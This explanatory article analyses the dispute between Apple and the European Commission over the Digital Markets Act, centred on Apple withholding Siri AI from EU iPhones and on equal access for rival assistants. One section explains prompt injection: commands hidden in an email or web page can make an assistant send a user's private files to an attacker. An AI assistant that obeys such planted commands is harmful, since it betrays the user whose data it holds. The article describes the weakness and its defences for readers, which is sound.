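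The European Commission did the opposite of what Apple wanted. In *DMA Review*, a set of questions and answers on the outcome, it made AI a priority and said it would assess whether to designate some AI services as virtual assistants. Some respondents to the consultation had named Siri as a candidate. By April 2026, no company had notified the Commission of an assistant that met the size thresholds.

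### The sources Apple cited

Seventeen of Apple's 18 footnotes cite outside sources. Seven of those rely at least partly on the technology trade association CCIA or on Chamber of Progress, an American lobby group funded by technology companies. Apple discloses that CCIA commissioned one of the reports, by the law firm King & Spalding, but does not mention that Apple is a CCIA member.

Apple also cites independent academics, but some of their work offers limited support. To back its claim of biased enforcement, Apple quotes a passage from a 2025 article by Jasper van den Boom, which describes a hypothetical case in which the Commission pursues Apple and ignores the same behaviour by Microsoft. Apple also cites a 2021 article by Pablo Ibáñez Colomo that analyses the draft law, so its account of how companies might exploit the rules is a prediction.

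In November 2025 Apple published a study it had commissioned from the consultancy Analysis Group. According to MacRumors (2025), the study found that lower App Store fees in the EU had not led to lower prices for consumers. This is a fair challenge to anyone who promised cheaper apps, but a weaker argument for repeal, because the DMA is also meant to give developers fairer terms, and a developer who keeps the savings has benefited.

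### The response from Brussels

The Commission rejected repeal within a day. AFP (2025) reported that its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission had no intention of abolishing the law and that Apple had contested every part of it since it took effect. According to iClarified, he also said companies naturally want to "defend their profits at all costs".

BEUC, the federation of European consumer groups, disputed Apple's claim to speak for users. In *The Digital Markets Act is good for European consumers* (2025), BEUC's director general, Agustín Reyna, called it "particularly disingenuous" to use customers' alleged discontent to attack the law and argued that consumers would benefit sooner if Apple complied properly. BEUC pointed to wider choice of browsers and payment services, and said it would support the Commission in court over Apple's fine. It did not respond to Apple's examples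 about notifications and Wi-Fi.

In its review seven months later, the Commission concluded that the DMA was "fit for purpose" and needed no amendment. This ruled out, for the time being, every demand that required changing the law, including the independent agency, the new proportionality test and the commitments procedure. The Commission reasoned that two years of experience was too little to justify a revision, and it rejected calls for a stricter law for the same reason.

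Most of the pressure came from supporters of robust enforcement. They were the majority of respondents to the Commission's main consultation, which received 290 contributions. Gatekeepers sent only 14 of these, although about 27% of respondents declared some link to a gatekeeper, which could be as slight as selling an app through its store. Table.Media's *DMA review* (2026) reports that pressure for tougher enforcement was also growing in Parliament.

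Commission staff also cited evidence against Apple's view that the browser choice screen addresses a "theoretical concern". Mozilla reported that daily use of its Firefox browser on iPhones had doubled in Germany and France. Epic Games said the share of people who gave up while installing its app store fell from 65% to 25% after Apple simplified the process in July 2025. Both figures come from Apple's competitors, but the second is hard to reconcile with Apple's demand that regulators ignore uptake when they judge compliance, because if a change to the installation screens can have such an effect, low uptake may be a sign of poor compliance.

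The Commission moved toward Apple's position on some smaller points. It promised to keep compliance costs in mind, simplify its reporting templates and consider changes to its procedures. It was already writing guidelines with the EU's data protection board on how the DMA fits with privacy law, which partly meets Apple's demand to involve specialists more. Apple had complained that the DMA's advisory group of regulators never discussed the obligations at issue in Apple's cases, but the group's rules bar it from ongoing proceedings. The EU's cybersecurity agency is not a member of the group.

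Apple made more progress on fees through negotiation. It had asked for a right to charge developers for its services when they steer customers elsewhere, but the review left Article 5(4) unchanged. Four months later, the Commission welcomed Apple's new business terms, which include such a charge.

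## Withholding Siri AI from iPhones in the EU

Apple has twice kept major AI features off iPhones in the EU and blamed the DMA. The first time, in June 2024, it said it would not release Apple Intelligence there that year because the law's interoperability requirements could force it to compromise privacy and security. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, took this as an admission that Apple wanted to offer AI only where it did not have to let competitors in.

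According to *Siri AI* (Aymeric, 2026), Apple Intelligence launched in the United States in late October 2024 and reached European iPhones about five months later, in April 2025. The EU had not changed the law between the two launches. The update that brought the features to Europe also added French, German, Italian and Spanish, so unfinished language support may explain part of the wait.

This precedent is only a rough guide to what will happen with Siri AI, the rebuilt assistant that Apple announced on 8 June 2026. Apple Intelligence mainly rewrote text, summarised notifications and made images. Siri AI can also act inside other apps, so rivals have more to ask Apple for.

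### The dispute since June 2026

On the day it announced Siri AI, Apple published an explanation, *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), which said the assistant would not ship in the EU with the new iPhone and iPad software and gave no date for a later release. People in the EU could use it on Macs and on the Vision Pro headset, whose operating systems the Commission has not designated under the DMA. They could not use it on an Apple Watch, because the watch needs a paired iPhone with Siri AI. Some early reports, including Stan's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (2026), wrongly said that Watch owners would get it.

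Developers in the EU could also no longer test the new features in their iPhone, iPad and Watch apps. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, blamed regulators' "refusal to engage constructively" on solutions that protected privacy and security.

The Commission replied on 9 June. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that nothing in the DMA prevented Apple from introducing new products and that the decision was Apple's alone (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*). Regnier said Apple had asked for an 18-month exemption instead of looking for a solution that complied with the law. He compared the Commission to a police officer, who cannot excuse a driver from the speed limit.

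Tim Cook, Apple's outgoing chief executive, discussed the matter by video on 30 June with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. An EU spokesperson called it a "constructive exchange" and said work would continue. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*, noted that neither side said what they had agreed and inferred that they had agreed on very little.

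In its Q&A for citizens, the European Commission says that Apple must give other companies access to features equivalent to those its own products use, "subject to user consent". It adds that it will keep discussing a safe and compliant solution with Apple.

Apple released iOS 27 on 14 September without Siri AI in the EU. On 13 October it softened its language, saying in the small print of its product announcements that it was working constructively with the EU to find a way forward, according to *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU* (Schwuchow, 2026). The same day, it announced HomeView, a home tablet with a speaker, and said it would not sell the device in the EU.

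In the most hopeful report since then, the journalist Malte Kirchner said on his podcast he had heard at an Apple event that the outlook was better than the small print suggested. mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) relayed this on 2 November and guessed that Siri AI would arrive in spring 2027. By early December, neither Apple nor the Commission had announced a launch date, an agreement or a formal proceeding on Siri AI.

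### What a rival assistant would need

A phone normally keeps apps apart, so a weather app cannot read a user's messages or press buttons in a banking app. This separation limits the damage a badly made or malicious app can do, but it also stops an ordinary app from working as a full assistant.

To book a restaurant that a friend suggested and pay the deposit, an assistant has to find the friend's message, identify the restaurant, check the user's calendar, open a booking app, choose a table and authorise the payment. Each step crosses a boundary between apps, so an assistant that can only answer questions in its own window could explain how to make the booking but could not make it.

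Equal access would let a competitor's assistant carry out the same steps as Siri AI. According to Quartz (2026), the permissions at issue cover messages, purchases, files and actions that run across several apps. The competitor would still have to build its own model and persuade people to use it.

In March, Bloomberg's *Apple to Open Siri to Rival AI Assistants in Strategy Shift* (2026) reported that Apple planned to let outside AI services work with Siri, as OpenAI's ChatGPT already did. Under such an arrangement, Siri can pass a question to another company's model but remains the assistant that controls the phone. This is more limited than the access at issue in the DMA dispute, which is about whether another assistant can take over that role.

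Apple responded with the Trusted System Agent, an intermediary between rival assistants and the phone. Apple says it would give the assistants safe access to "the same features and capabilities as Siri AI". Apple's public statement does not explain the design, but such an intermediary would presumably check a rival's request against rules and the user's permissions, then hand over the data or carry out the action itself, without ever giving the rival direct control of the other app.

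Apple has not published the details that would determine whether this satisfies the DMA. Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026) reported that Apple's proposal would protect privacy by limiting the data virtual assistants could access. If those limits applied equally to Siri AI, rivals could compete on the same terms. But if Siri AI could read a whole conversation while a rival saw only one message, the rival would give worse answers however good its model was. An intermediary could also slow rivals down or ask their users for confirmation more often.

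### The disputed 18 months

Apple and the Commission appear to be describing the same plan. Apple wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU and roll out the Trusted System Agent gradually over 18 months. The Commission describes this as a request for an exemption of "18+ months". Apple emphasises that rivals would eventually get access, while the Commission emphasises that Siri AI would have it first.

Apple's word "gradually" implies that rivals would have received some functions before the 18 months were over, but Apple has not said which ones. "Exemption" would be a harsh description if rivals could have read messages and acted in other apps within weeks, but a fair one if the important functions came last.

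The Commission also says that Apple never made a "concrete proposal for interoperability" that met the law's requirements. Apple says that the Commission accepted none of its proposals. Both statements can be true, since Apple may have made concrete proposals that did not comply. Regnier went further on 9 June, saying that Apple had been unable to develop solutions that met the EU's own standards on privacy and security, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. Apple defended itself on those same grounds. The Commission's Q&A does not specify which standards the proposals failed to meet.

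Eighteen months is not unusual for this kind of engineering. In its March 2025 decisions, the Commission allowed Apple up to 18 months to develop a solution that another company had requested, and more than two years to finish opening automatic audio switching. Those timetables mostly covered features that Apple's own products already had. The Commission's position on Siri AI is closer to its rule for new functions within the nine connected-device features, which Apple must share as soon as its own products have them. Apple may take as long as it needs to do the engineering, but Siri AI has to wait until that work is done.

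The Commission's main argument for this is that a head start could decide the market. Regnier said that under Apple's plan, rivals to Siri AI, which he noted was "powered by Google", would not have had an equal chance of being chosen by iPhone users. Siri comes with the phone, and people might spend those 18 months learning to use it and building a history of conversations. App developers would adapt their apps to it first. By the time rivals got the same functions, many users would have little reason to switch.

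That risk is plausible, but nobody has measured it. Apple trails some of its competitors in AI, and many iPhone owners already use ChatGPT or another assistant as an ordinary app. A much better product might still win them over after a delay. The DMA's duties apply without proof of harm, so the Commission doesn't have to show that Siri AI would dominate.

The current stalemate does not help rivals much either. Article 6(7) entitles them to the features that Apple's services use, but rivals have a weaker claim to the new functions that come with Siri AI while it is missing from iPhones in the EU. Apple therefore loses sales and goodwill by waiting, but gives other assistants little advantage on the iPhone.

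### Hijacked assistants

Apple's security argument is based on a real weakness in AI agents, known as prompt injection. A language model receives both the user's instructions and the material it is working on as text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. An attacker can therefore hide a command in an email or web page. An assistant asked to summarise it may follow the command and, for example, send private files to the attacker.

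Security researchers have repeatedly shown this, including with widely used commercial assistants. Developers can make attacks harder by training models to ignore such commands, filtering what the models read and asking the user to confirm risky actions, but none of these defences stops every attack. Apple is right that an assistant able to read messages, spend money and change files is a more serious target than a chatbot, because an attacker could do more damage with it.

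But Siri AI has the same weakness. Apple says it protects users by processing data on the device or in Private Cloud Compute, its system for extending the iPhone's protections to its servers. These measures limit who can see the data, but they don't stop a model from obeying a malicious email. Apple's best argument is that it can test and quickly repair its own assistant, whereas it would have to open the phone to assistants from companies with very different standards, some of which might want the data for themselves.

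The Commission stresses user consent, but this solves only part of the problem. Consent works fairly well against an assistant that openly collects too much data, because users can refuse to install it, but it works badly against hijacking. Someone who lets an assistant read their email has not agreed to let it follow instructions that a stranger puts in a message. The user's friends also have not agreed to let the assistant read their messages.

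Apple has a stronger argument under the law's safeguard for integrity. A rule that every assistant must ask the user before making a payment could count as a strictly necessary and proportionate measure, as could a security check before an assistant gets access to messages. Measures against attacks that change settings or files would be easier to justify than measures against attacks that only copy photos, since the safeguard does not mention privacy. Apple's case would also be stronger if it held Siri AI to the same rules. An intermediary might well qualify, but a general delay for all rivals, however careful they are, would be harder to defend as strictly necessary.

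Apple overstates what the Commission has publicly asked for. It says regulators want it to give any AI system "nearly unlimited access" to the device, without the user's continuing control. The standard in the Commission's Q&A is access equivalent to what Apple's own products get, so rivals would get nearly unlimited access only if Siri AI had it. Officials may have demanded more in private, where most of the discussion took place.

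The Mac also complicates Apple's argument. Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* points out that Apple is launching Siri AI on the Mac, even though macOS is relatively unrestricted and already runs other companies' software. An AI agent on a Mac can read files and control other programs if the user allows it. Apple therefore already lets its customers take a similar risk on a device that holds many of the same messages and photos, although it could reply that people carry their phones everywhere and expect them to be safer than computers.

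### Google and Android

The Commission has applied the same article to Google's AI. In January 2026 it opened a specification proceeding on how Google must give other AI services access to the Android features available to Google's own AI services, such as Gemini. Google objected, much as Apple does, that further rules would compromise privacy, security and innovation.

In April, the Commission sent Google proposed measures that would let rival assistants carry out tasks in the apps on an Android phone. The Commission's examples are sending an email through the user's preferred app, ordering food and sharing a photo with friends. This is close to the access that Apple refuses to give rivals, which makes it hard to argue that the Commission invented a special demand for Siri AI.

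The Commission invited comments on the measures and had until July to adopt a binding decision. The final terms could differ from the April proposals, so the proposals are better evidence of how the Commission interprets Article 6(7) than of Google's current obligations.

Apple could reasonably ask why Siri AI cannot launch on terms similar to Google's. Gemini was already on European phones when the proceeding began, and the Commission chose a procedure that carries no fine. Gemini stayed on the market while the Commission set out to define equal access, although this also gave Gemini a head start.

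Apple would risk a large fine if it launched Siri AI in the EU before rivals had equal access. By June 2026 the Commission had told Apple directly that this was unlawful, so Apple could hardly claim later that the rules were unclear. Regnier's statement that nothing in the DMA prohibits the launch is correct but incomplete, because the law allows Apple to release Siri AI but, as the Commission reads it, not before rivals have equal access.

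Apple could also have asked for its own specification proceeding, but it may have been reluctant because it was already challenging two such decisions in court. A proceeding opened in June could have ended by December. The informal talks have lasted as long without a published result.

### Whether Apple is withholding Siri AI to put pressure on Brussels

Several commentators think that Apple is using its customers' frustration to change the Commission's position. The best known, Bloomberg's Apple reporter Mark Gurman, wrote in his newsletter of 4 October that he expected no European release on iPhones before 2027, and suggested that Apple was counting on unhappy users to turn against the regulator. Van Genabith (2026), in *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa*, reports the theory under a headline about blackmail but presents it as Gurman's assessment and notes that Apple has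 not confirmed it.

The way Apple announced the delay supports him. In *Siri AI (nicht) in Europa*, Nicolas (2026) found the delay less remarkable than the unusually sharp press release, which he read as an attempt to control from the start how people understood the delay. thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Apple europe dma siri ai* (2026), a copy of an article by The Verge, contrasts the keynote segment and press briefings that Apple devoted to the EU with its one-sentence footnote on China. Apple would not have needed to treat the two so differently if it had only wanted to tell customers what they could buy.

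Nine months earlier, Apple had asked for the DMA's repeal and warned that some AI features might never reach Europe. Publicising a missing product would be consistent with both continuing that campaign and sincerely believing the warning, so the sequence of events does not establish Apple's motive.

mobiFlip suspects a simpler reason, that Siri AI was unfinished and the EU made a convenient culprit. Language gave this theory some support at first, because the assistant launched only in English. It has become weaker since late October, when Apple added French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish, as AppleInsider's *Siri AI expands to five more languages* (2026) reported. German was still missing, according to Nicolas (2026), in *Siri AI*. But Apple now has a version that much of the EU could use in its own language, and it still does not offer it on iPhones there.

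Apple's own losses count somewhat against the theory that it is withholding Siri AI to pressure the EU. It is selling new iPhones in Europe without their most heavily promoted feature, and it cannot offer HomeView there at all. A company might accept such losses to weaken a law it dislikes, but fear of a very large fine would lead it to the same decision. Apple's milder tone in October is ambiguous too. Apple and the Commission had settled their fee dispute in August, so Apple may have decided that cooperation worked better than complaint, or the talks may have gone well.

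Apple's engineering work would provide better evidence. Pixel Envy mentions a reported remark from Apple that no engineers were working on opening Siri AI to rivals. If that is accurate and remained true through the autumn, it would be hard to reconcile with Apple's promise to keep working on a European release. Dated plans showing steady work on the Trusted System Agent would count in Apple's favor, as would a proposal that gave rivals the most important functions at launch. Internal messages about public opinion in Europe would reveal even more, and a court case could make some of them public.

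If Apple eventually releases Siri AI with working access for rival assistants, engineering time will look like a good explanation for the delay. If it releases Siri AI soon after the Commission gives way on the timetable, with little new access for other assistants, Gurman's reading will look much stronger.
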